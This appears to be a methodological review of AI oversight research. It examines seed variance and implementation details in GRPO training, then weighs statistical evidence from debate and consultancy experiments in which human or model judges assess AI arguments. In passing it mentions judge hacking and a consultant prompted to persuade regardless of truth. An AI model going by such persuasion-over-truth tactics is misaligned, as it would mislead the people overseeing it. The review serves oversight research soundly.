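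In debate, the two-point gain that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report is about five standard errors if the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.5 points, but only half a standard error if it is 5 points.

### Where a tenfold difference could come from

The test alone can cause much of the variation in scores. Without any retraining, the standard deviation of R1-Distill's scores was sixteen times larger on AIME'24 than on MATH500. Grading more answers per problem reduces this noise. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, each AIME score is based on 256 attempts per problem, which limits sampling noise to about 0.3 points, so most of the paper's 0.6-point spread probably comes from training.

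Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model three times and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Sampling noise can't explain this spread, because they used the same 1,000 questions each time and the model always picked its most likely next word. The seed changed only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the small set of weights they trained. *WinDOM* used the same kind of decoding, but its three runs stayed within a point of each other.

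Runs may differ partly because a model can pick up a habit that affects hundreds of answers at once. The low-scoring Greek run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. In another comparison, changing the seed moved a model from answering "true" to answering "unknown" on many logic questions. Reinforcement learning directly rewards correct answers in a readable form, so it may remove some of this variation. In the same project, it cut the share of badly formatted answers from 24% to 2.5%.

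Training length probably also affects how much runs vary. Zheng and colleagues compared their runs after 6,000 steps, while *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* stopped after 200. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained with different rewards scored from 7.3% to 73.2% on a programming test after one pass through the training data, mainly because some had learned the answer format sooner. After five passes, their scores were similar. Those models differed in their rewards and not only in their seeds, but repeated runs with the same reward could also be at different stages of learning when they are compared.

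Short runs also make the choice of checkpoint important. In the school-maths study, one seed peaked at 55.3% and finished 3.3 points lower, while the other reached its highest score, 53.6%, at the end. The first run therefore looks better by peak score but worse by final score, although both used identical settings.

Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for theirs, which they estimate at 4.4. That estimate is about nine times the 0.5 points from the large programming model, but if scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the ratio extends from about 1.4 to 55. The standard deviations in the two studies probably do differ, but six runs are too few to tell whether the true ratio is two or twenty.

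### One reward, three seeds, opposite signs

Safety experiments often study something other than accuracy. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a Qwen model with GRPO to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One version of the reward counted only correct decisions. The other added a 30% bonus if a correct decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They trained three models with each reward.

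To measure dependence on the reasoning afterwards, they counted how many decisions changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway and how many changed when they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. If the content of the reasoning matters, keeping half of it should preserve more decisions than filler does. Before training, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and the cut changed 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 points.

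| Gap after training, in points | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| Reward with the bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

Each of the six gaps is statistically significant on its own. Judging by the p-values, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of about 2 points, but the three accuracy-only runs have a standard deviation of 9.1, so nearly all of that variation must come from training. The two averages differ by 5.6 points with a standard error of about 5.4, so the bonus may have had no effect. A team with one run of each kind could have reported a gain of 18 points from the bonus (seed 2) or a loss of 4.7 (seed 3).

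The accuracy reward never scored this kind of dependence, so nothing pushed the three runs towards the same value. Some other unrewarded outcomes also vary more than accuracy does. In the large programming models, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points for the solve rate, but up to 3.3 points for the share of hard problems with wrong or crashing programs. In *QLPO*, answer length varied by about 12% of its average between ordinary GRPO runs. In the Greek models, however, accuracy varied more than the unrewarded outcome. All three reasoned in Greek every time, while their accuracy varied by 7.7 points.

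Experimenters need to know how much the particular outcome they are studying varies between runs. For example, a small spread in accuracy is weak evidence that judge hacking, which nobody sets out to reward, will also vary little.

### Problems that teach nothing

Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, a group of answers that all get the same reward has zero advantages and doesn't affect the model. In the original runs by Mendi and Bent, this happened to about 15 of every 16 groups. Each update used 16 problems, so only about one problem per update affected the model, or about 150 over a whole run. With so few, chance differences in which problems these were could easily have affected the results.

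Some programs average over all 16 groups, which gives the single useful group a weight of 1/16, while others discard the empty groups first, which gives it a weight of 1. Common optimisers rescale their updates, which undoes part of this difference, but not all of it when the number of useful groups keeps changing. In the school-maths study, that number also differed between seeds. Useful answers fell from 184 to 144 out of 256 in one run and rose from 112 to 168 in the other.

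### Averaging over answers or over tokens

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training adjusts the probability of each one. Suppose it writes G answers to a problem, and answer i has nᵢ tokens and advantage Aᵢ. The ratio ρᵢₜ compares the new and old probabilities of token t in that answer. As Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, explain, the original GRPO averages within each answer first. Leaving out the clipping, it maximises

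(1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ.

A later version called DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group together:

(1/Σᵢ nᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ.

Suppose a right answer has 200 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a wrong answer has 800 tokens and an advantage of −1. The original formula gives each answer a total weight of 0.5, so each token gets 0.0025 in the right answer and −0.000625 in the wrong one. The DAPO formula gives every token 0.001 with the appropriate sign, so the right answer's total weight is 0.2 and the wrong answer's is 0.8.

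The original formula divides by the answer's length, so the penalty per token for a wrong answer shrinks as the answer grows, and a model can learn to ramble when it is wrong. A third version, Dr. GRPO, which Zheng and colleagues used, removes this bias by dividing by a constant instead.

Answer length can affect accuracy as well as compute. Nohara and colleagues trained models with various length penalties and often found that accuracy was highest at intermediate lengths. One model scored 19.5% on AIME'24 with the DAPO formula and answers of over 12,000 tokens, but 24.7% with a penalty that shortened them to about 6,600. A five-point difference on 30 problems is not strong evidence by itself, though the same pattern appeared on several tests and with several kinds of penalty. In debate training, changing the word limit would change how much weight each token gets in training as well as what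 the judge reads.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most training systems use one program, the sampler, to generate answers quickly and another, the trainer, to update the model. Both load the same weights, but rounding differences like those in the Breakout runs can make them assign slightly different probabilities, μ in the sampler and π in the trainer, to the same token. The update is calculated as if the trainer had generated the answers. Because the sampler generated them, a correct calculation has to weight each answer by the product of π/μ over all its tokens.

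Many programs leave this out and use the trainer to calculate the old probability in ρ as well, so ρ starts at exactly 1 and the mismatch doesn't show. Even tiny errors per token accumulate. If π and μ differ by 1% on each of 5,000 tokens, in random directions, the product over all the tokens is typically wrong by a factor of about two. If they differ by 0.1% per token, it is typically wrong by about 7%.

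The number format affects the size of these errors. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 8 significant binary digits, while FP16 keeps 11 and rounds eight times more finely. Nohara and colleagues used FP16 for all their training, following a 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues that proposed it as a remedy for the mismatch, and updated the model only on answers from its current version. Zheng and colleagues used BF16 and sent new weights to the sampler after every four updates, so some answers came from a slightly older model. Their spreads were still small, which suggests that a moderate mismatch need not make training erratic.

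Software can also change between experiments. Verma once traced a failed reproduction to a changed library, not the seed. If a team runs its baseline months before its new method, a sampler update in between could cause part of the difference in results.

### Gains that depend on the starting model

All the models Hochlehnert and colleagues retested after reinforcement learning are based on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. Even within that family, reinforcement learning helped base models a lot and most versions of R1-Distill only a little. Base models often score below their ability because they answer in the wrong form. One small Qwen base model scored 3.3% on MATH500, while the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions scored 57.5%. Part of a base model's gain from reinforcement learning may therefore come from learning to answer in the right form.

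A weak starting point can also prevent learning altogether. *WinDOM* applied GRPO directly to a base model with 2 billion parameters, but formatting errors dominated the reward and accuracy never passed 30%.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared model families directly, although for supervised training, by applying similar Greek fine-tuning to models from Alibaba, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Afterwards, all of them reasoned in Greek on 97% to 98% of questions, but the effect on token use differed in direction. Alibaba's Qwen model used a third as many tokens as before, one NVIDIA model used about the same number, and the OpenAI model used 1.6 times as many. A study of Qwen alone would have reported a large drop in token use.

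Training with random rewards can help show whether a gain comes from the method or from the starting model. If a model improves even when its rewards carry no information, its improvement with real rewards overstates how much it learned from them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran this control and found that random rewards left the formatting problems unchanged, so the real reward was responsible for fixing them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards more widely, on models including OLMo-2 and with up to 32 training seeds in a comparison. It treats each seed as one observation, regardless of how many checkpoints and questions were tested.

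The measured spreads, like the gains, may depend on the model family. The figures in *QLPO*, *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, *Why2Speak* and the smaller of the two programming experiments come from Qwen models, so an oversight experiment that trains another family can't safely use them for its error bars.

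## Debate experiments with human judges

The results of debate experiments with human judges depend on who judges, who argues and which questions are debated. The samples are small because collecting data from people is slow. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to go from pilots to final results, and ended with 413 judged sessions.

### One reading test, opposite results

Three experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. People who had read a story argued for the right answer and a wrong one, and a judge who had not read it chose between the two answers.

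Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to produce short arguments with supporting quotations. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could consult the whole story. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers in earlier tests. Judges scored 68.0% on these questions with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw the quotations, and 71.7% when they saw both the quotations and the arguments, so adding the arguments did not improve accuracy. If three workers judged each of these roughly 740 questions under each condition, and their answers were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of adding arguments runs from about −4 to +1 points.

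In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, allowed them five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals. When wrong answers carried a heavier penalty, judges abstained more and were right 66.7% of the time without arguments and 64.7% with them.

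The statistical test in the two-turn study correctly compared results within each judge, but its degrees of freedom imply that there were only 13 judges. If the effect of arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of ten points (a figure assumed for illustration), the 95% confidence interval would extend six points either side of the estimate. A modest benefit from two-turn debate therefore remains possible.

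Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. Judges saw only the quotations debaters chose to reveal, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points.

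| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | Drawn from 19 students and researchers |
| Access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Quotations only |
| Exchange | One argument per side | Arguments and rebuttals | 2.7 rounds on average, with questions from the judge |
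| Compared with | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time |
| Effect of debate, in points | −1.6 | −2.6 | +10 |

Michael and colleagues used longer debates, a wider knowledge gap and questions from the judge, but they also changed the baseline, which probably matters at least as much. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to the evidence, whereas Michael and colleagues tested whether debate improves on consultancy, so the findings could both be true.

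Michael and colleagues did not test judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so it is unclear how much of the judges' 84% accuracy in debates came from the arguments. Debate's advantage can't be explained by how much was quoted, because consultants revealed more of the story (5.8%, against 3.5% in debates). But a dishonest consultant can leave out evidence against their answer, and 13 of the 25 wrong verdicts in consultancy involved a judge who could not get the consultant to reveal the key evidence.

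### Sessions that share judges

The p-value of 0.04 assumes that all 250 sessions are independent. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, because the same people judged repeatedly, some questions came up in several debates, and some stories supplied several questions. Judges also differed in skill, and the best two were right in all 36 of their debates. If strong judges handled more debates than consultancies, their skill explains part of the ten-point gap.

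This is more of a concern because data collection began in February 2023 but consultancy started only in June, and the mix of participants changed over those months. Michael and colleagues ran checks with partial controls, but the simple interval already touches zero, so even a small allowance for repeated judges could extend it below zero.

They also tested GPT-4 as the debater, and judges answered correctly in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. They suggest from this that more skilled debaters make debate work better and consultancy work worse. That would be very good news for oversight of stronger systems, but the evidence is weak. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 13 points larger with human debaters than with GPT-4, but the interval, −4 to 29, includes zero. GPT-4 also differed from the human debaters in more than skill, since it quoted less than half as much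 of the story and often repeated itself.

### An adviser who is usually right

A judge who always agrees with a consultant scores only 50%. Real AI systems are right more often than that, so always agreeing with them is a stronger baseline. In "open consultancy", the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple forms of help against this baseline in *Confirmation bias*.

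In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language) while chatting with GPT-3.5. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four, a score of 75%. Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. The group without arguments did significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003), and the group with arguments did not (p = 0.37). This does not show that arguments helped, because the published intervals for the two groups imply a difference between −2 and +10 points, which includes zero.

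In an exploratory analysis, arguments improved participants' accuracy when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), though each participant saw only one such question. Oversight is meant for these cases, so the result deserves a planned test.

The second study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and half of the freelancers also received an AI-written list of things to look up. Average accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Assuming equal groups, the interval for the effect runs from about −3 to +1 points, so this null result is quite informative. It may reflect these lists more than guided research in general, because experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

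Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Ten people who worked without any AI also averaged 73%, although with so few people the interval runs from about 64% to 82%.

Scores in this study varied much more between questions (standard deviation 0.85 on a log-odds scale) than between participants (0.29). A new set of 48 questions could therefore shift average scores more than a new set of participants would. The choice of questions matters less for the comparison between the groups, because both answered the same ones.

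Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from the more optimistic study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On the specialised exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy can beat either alone without anyone catching an error, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person does.

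This explanation is plausible, but the message counts can't confirm it, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The tests also treated the roughly 400 conversations in the original data as independent, even though they came from a handful of people. On the reading questions, message counts and accuracy were unrelated.

None of this is evidence against full debate. In *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the same work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say their null results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

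### Correcting mistaken beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each judge only one debate or consultancy to avoid repeated judging. They wrote ten pairs of statements on each of ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, one arguing for the true statement and the other for the false one. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the arguments. Roughly half started with a false belief about the general topic.

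They recruited about 690 people for five experiments and report keeping 507, although the group sizes in their results add up to 493. Three groups answered a question, read a debate, and then answered the same question again. Two of those groups also discussed it, one with other people and one with AI models, but only after giving their second answer. The fourth group, of 89 people, answered a related question after the debate, and the fifth had a consultancy instead of a debate.

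The published percentages reveal how many judges changed their minds in each direction. If b judges out of n moved from wrong to right and c moved from right to wrong, accuracy changed by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

| Group | Judges | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | +16.3 (6.6 to 26.0) |
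| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 | +11.0 (3.1 to 19.0) |
| Debate, then discussion with AI | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 | +3.8 (−6.7 to 14.3) |
| These three combined | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 | +10.2 (4.8 to 15.6) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | −2.5 (−16.8 to 11.8) |

The headline result is in the first row, with p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests. It is also the largest of three estimates of nearly the same thing, so the combined figure of about ten points is a better estimate of the effect of reading one of these debates.

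After a debate, 35% of the judges who started with the wrong answer switched, compared with 16% of those who started with the right one. After a consultancy, the rates were 41% and 44%. If the judges had simply guessed again after a debate, both groups would have switched equally often, so the difference is good evidence that the debates moved people towards the truth.

### Debate against consultancy

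Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. This does not establish that debate works better than consultancy, because a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another can occur even when the true effects are the same. A true gain of ten points in both groups would fit both the interval for debate (6.6 to 26.0) and the interval for consultancy (−16.8 to 11.8).

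The right test compares the two changes directly. For the debate-only group, debate's advantage in improvement is 18.8 points (interval 1.6 to 36.0), but more than half of that comes from the group's lower starting score. Final accuracies differed by only 8.9 points (−6.0 to 23.8). With all three debate groups combined, the advantage in improvement is 12.7 points (−2.6 to 27.9).

Debate is probably better than consultancy here, but these data are not conclusive. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 80 consultancy judges, so recruiting more of them would have reduced it much more than adding another debate group. Pay also differed, averaging £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the debate-only group, which could have affected judges' effort.

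### Only ten topics

The 100 pairs of statements are not independent tests, because pairs on the same topic can share a premise. Every false statement about supersonic aircraft, for example, depends on the claim that nobody has built a reliable one. If a debater argues that point unusually well or badly, judgments across the whole topic shift in the same direction.

Carro and colleagues estimate that model judges' judgments on the same topic have a correlation of at most 0.04, which they describe as nearly uncorrelated. Even a correlation this small matters when each topic has many judgments, because the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of judgments per topic and r is the correlation. With 324 human judges, or about 32 per topic, a correlation of 0.04 would more than double the variance. Because there are only ten topics, the interval should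 also extend 2.26 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. With both changes, the interval for the combined gain would run from about 1 to 20 points. Calculating clustered standard errors would check this.

In all ten topics, the true side says that some achievement is real or under way, and the false side says that it hasn't happened or can't. Debates could therefore have raised scores on every topic by making judges more willing to believe in new technology, without helping them weigh arguments. New topics would rule this out if the impressive-sounding claim were false in about half of them, but adding more judges would not.

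Judges may also react differently when they hold strong views. In Michael and colleagues' debates, 91% of judges began with a probability between 45% and 55%, and probably few of Carro and colleagues' participants cared much about exascale computing. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on 121 fact-checked claims about COVID-19, a topic chosen because people already disagreed about it, using judges with different prior beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues, debate outperformed consultancy, with smaller gains for human judges than in their own study. The COVID-19 claims are also closely related, because someone who distrusts health authorities may reject many of them for the same reason. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but with model judges.

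### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues showed their debates to AI judges too, and the results depended heavily on the model.

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No added belief** | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |
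| **True or false belief in the prompt** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 60.9% | 0.022 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 60.1% | < 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% | 50.8% | 1.0 |

The paper's title oversimplifies by contrasting humans, who correct their judgments, with weaker models, which do not. Most of the models were already accurate before the debate and had little room to improve, whereas the human judges started near 50%. When the researchers told the models to hold a true or false belief, the models' starting accuracy fell to about 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained as much as the human judges did. Even this comparison is awkward, because the researchers instructed the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that keeps its answer may just be following the first instruction.

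Averages can also hide opposite effects. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the model started with a true belief, but lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with a false one. In the debate-only human group, the accuracy of judges with false beliefs rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. A developer who tested this protocol only with Claude Sonnet 4 would have missed its benefit to people.

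Only human studies can show how people respond to a debate, including how far they trust a confident AI and whether they keep looking for evidence against it. Model judges allow comparisons that human judges can't make. Someone who has read a debate can't forget it before judging the same question after a consultancy. Fresh copies of a model can judge the question in both formats, and judge the debate again with the speakers' order reversed, so each question serves as its own control. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 model judgments this way, but even thousands of verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4 are evidence about only one judge.

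## Debate experiments with model judges and untrained debaters

Most experiments on debate between language models involve no training. The experimenter writes a prompt for each role, existing models argue, and another model judges. The results don't depend on a training seed, but they can change with the questions, the wording of the prompts, the combination of judge and debaters, and the baseline. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for the choice of questions.

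### A story the judge cannot read

QuALITY, the reading test that had given opposite results with human debaters, gave a strong result with model debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a story and argue for either the right answer to a question or the most tempting wrong one. The judge never saw the story and read only up to 900 words of argument, in which a program marked the quotations that really appeared in the text.

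| Judge's accuracy (%) | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Without the story or any help | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| With the whole story | 92.5 | About 89, from earlier tests |

The model judge answered 400 questions, so the standard errors are at most 2.5 points, and a 28-point gain is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions. Debate recovered about 62% of the performance gap between a judge without the story and one with it, compared with 13% for consultancy. The human figures come from 953 judgments by 21 people. Debate clearly beat consultancy when people read a finished transcript (p = 0.001), but its advantage was barely significant when they could question the models along the way (p = 0.048).

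In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran a small version of the debate experiment using the original code, for about $60. Fleming predicted that debate would raise accuracy by at least 20% over a blind judge. GPT-4 Turbo played every role on 40 questions. The blind judge got 16 right (40%), and the judge who saw the debates got 33 (82.5%). If the two sets of verdicts are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 23 to 62 percentage points, all above the predicted minimum.

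The smaller differences in this replication are less certain. The judge was right 39 times out of 40 when the consultant argued for the right answer and 13 times out of 40 when the consultant argued for the wrong one, an average of 65%. Fleming's table gives this average as 57.5%, which doesn't match its own rows. Debate's lead over consultancy is therefore 17.5 points instead of 25, with an interval from about 3 to 32. When the judge could ask questions during the debate, it was right 75% of the time, only three fewer correct answers than in ordinary debate. Because Fleming used the same code, model and dataset, the replication provides no evidence about other tasks.

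Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested other tasks. In their main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 debated in front of four judges. In three of the nine tasks, the judge couldn't see the article the questions were based on: QuALITY, the reading test BoolQ, and a version of the science test GPQA with an article that explains the answer. In five others, which covered science, general knowledge, common misconceptions, logic and school maths, the judge saw everything. The ninth used questions with images, which only one judge could read. The table compares debate with the same judge answering alone.

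| Judge | Article hidden (3 tasks) | Nothing hidden, text only (5 tasks) | Images (1 task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The one significant gain on tasks without a hidden article is weak evidence, because it is the best of four results and would not be significant after correcting for four tests. The five text tasks have 640 questions in total. If accuracy was around 70%, the confidence interval for each comparison extends about five points either side, so debate may have helped a little on these tasks, but by much less than the 28-point gain on QuALITY.

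Hiding the text explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. When the judge can't read the story, debate provides facts through the debaters' quotations, while a judge answering alone has almost no information. When the judge can read everything, debate can add only reasoning. On the hidden-article tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article itself. Khan and colleagues also ran a few tests with nothing hidden and, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out, found that debate had no advantage over a judge answering alone. Neither study included the quotations-only control that Parrish and colleagues used with human judges, so we don't know how much the arguments helped beyond the quotations.

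### Consultants with and without a choice

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but half of their consultants had to defend a wrong answer. They therefore also analysed open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, and open debate, in which one debater argues for its preferred answer and an opponent must argue for the other. For both, they selected the existing conversations in which the assigned answer matched the model's preference. Gemini Pro 1.5 preferred the right answer on 88% of the hidden-article questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

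Debate lost its advantage against this baseline. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

However, open debate has a benefit that overall accuracy doesn't show. Judges mostly accepted what an open consultant argued, whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones. Suppose an adviser is right 84% of the time. A judge who always agrees scores 84%, and a judge who accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones scores about the same (0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.50 ≈ 0.84). Only the second judge would be useful in training, because the first gives the same reward to every answer.

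The benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues directly measures how much more a judge believes an agent that argues for the true answer than one that argues for the false answer. If *p*ₜ and *p*f are the probabilities the judge gives to the agent's answer being right in these two cases, the score used in their results simplifies to 2(*p*ₜ − *p*f). Halving the score gives the difference in percentage points.

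| Format | Extra belief in a truthful agent, in points |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 14 to 18 |
| Debate (four versions) | 68 to 71 |

Debate outperforms consultancy by 50 points or more, but it outperforms a judge working alone by only 7 to 9 points. The smaller lead is more relevant, though it comes from a small demonstration on school maths.

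Consultancy did much worse than a single argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that this is because asking questions makes a judge easier to manipulate, but a difference in prompts could also have caused it. The consultant was told that its arguments did not have to be correct and that its sole goal was to convince the judge. The debaters and the agent that gave a single argument had a different prompt, without that permission.

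### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed assigned positions from both debate and the baseline. In debate, the critic may agree with the proposer's solution, while in the baseline the proposer defends it without a critic. In both, the judge decides whether the solution is correct. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, three on 976 competitive programming problems and two on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

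The judges' score is macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. For each class, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the judge's labels for that class that are right, and recall R is the share of solutions in that class that the judge identifies. If 60.8% of a proposer's solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%, because it identifies no incorrect solutions and so has an F1 of zero for that class.

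Debate raised macro-F1 significantly on three of the five pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) then tested three pairings on more than 700 maths problems. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight resulting combinations.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy | Macro-F1 gain over a judge who sees only the solution | Accuracy gain over consultancy (95% interval) |
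|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +18.7 | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +15.2 | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) |
| Qwen 122B, 35B | Code | +14.0 | +17.2 | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) |
| gpt-oss 120B, 20B | Code | +1.4 | +0.2 | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) |
| Qwen 35B, 4B | Code | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |
| Qwen 122B, 35B | Maths | +15.5 | +4.9 | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) |
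| gpt-oss 120B, 20B | Maths | +6.4 | −0.4 | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) |
| Qwen 35B, 4B | Maths | +3.4 | −5.0 | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) |

Elasky and colleagues also report accuracy because a commenter objected to macro-F1. That metric favours judges who divide their verdicts evenly, and a judge who hears only the proposer tends to approve too much. The researchers replied that the difference in approval rates would give random judges a gain of only about one point on the large Qwen code pairing, compared with the 14 they observed. The same five gains are significant when measured by accuracy, but all are smaller. The large Qwen pairing's gain on maths falls from 15.5 points in macro-F1 to 2.5 in accuracy.

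On maths, the measured benefit of debate depends as much on the baseline as on the metric. Compared with judging from the solution alone, debate doesn't help the gpt-oss judge and lowers the small Qwen judge's score by five points. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that hearing a proposer defend its solution made judges approve many more wrong answers. Debate beat consultancy in these cases because consultancy had made the judge worse.

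Faults in the answer key can affect debate too. In the team's earlier experiments on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, judges approved 90% of the solutions marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The team traced the increase to errors in the benchmark. One task asks for dates from a range that includes both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the benchmark accepts only nine. The debaters gave ten and the judge approved, which was scored as a mistake by the judge. A largely automated review found at least one fault in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. The main experiments use other benchmarks.

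### Four clauses in a prompt

The judge's prompt for the programming problems contained four clauses about how to reach a verdict, including instructions to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. Elasky and colleagues removed all four for the large Qwen pairing. They also tried a larger judge, and both tests reused the existing debates.

| Macro-F1 (%) | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (95% interval) |
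|---|---|---|---|
| 35B judge, original prompt | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| 35B judge, simpler prompt | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) |
| 122B judge, original prompt | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| 122B judge, simpler prompt | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

The simpler prompt roughly halved the gain for the smaller judge, mostly by raising the consultancy score. Clauses in the original prompt seem to have made that judge reject correct solutions when no critic was present. The new estimate of 7.3 points is well below the original interval of 10.5 to 17.8, which accounted for variation in the sample of problems but not in the prompt.

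Simplifying the prompt in the same way lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in every format, including a fall from 78.7% to 73.2% in debate. Unreadable verdicts may explain part of that fall, since the share that the software could read dropped from over 99% to 87%. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat this prompt comparison on the puzzles, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there were each measured with only one prompt. In the experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, giving the judge worked examples changed little, and asking it to reason first either made no significant difference or lowered its accuracy.

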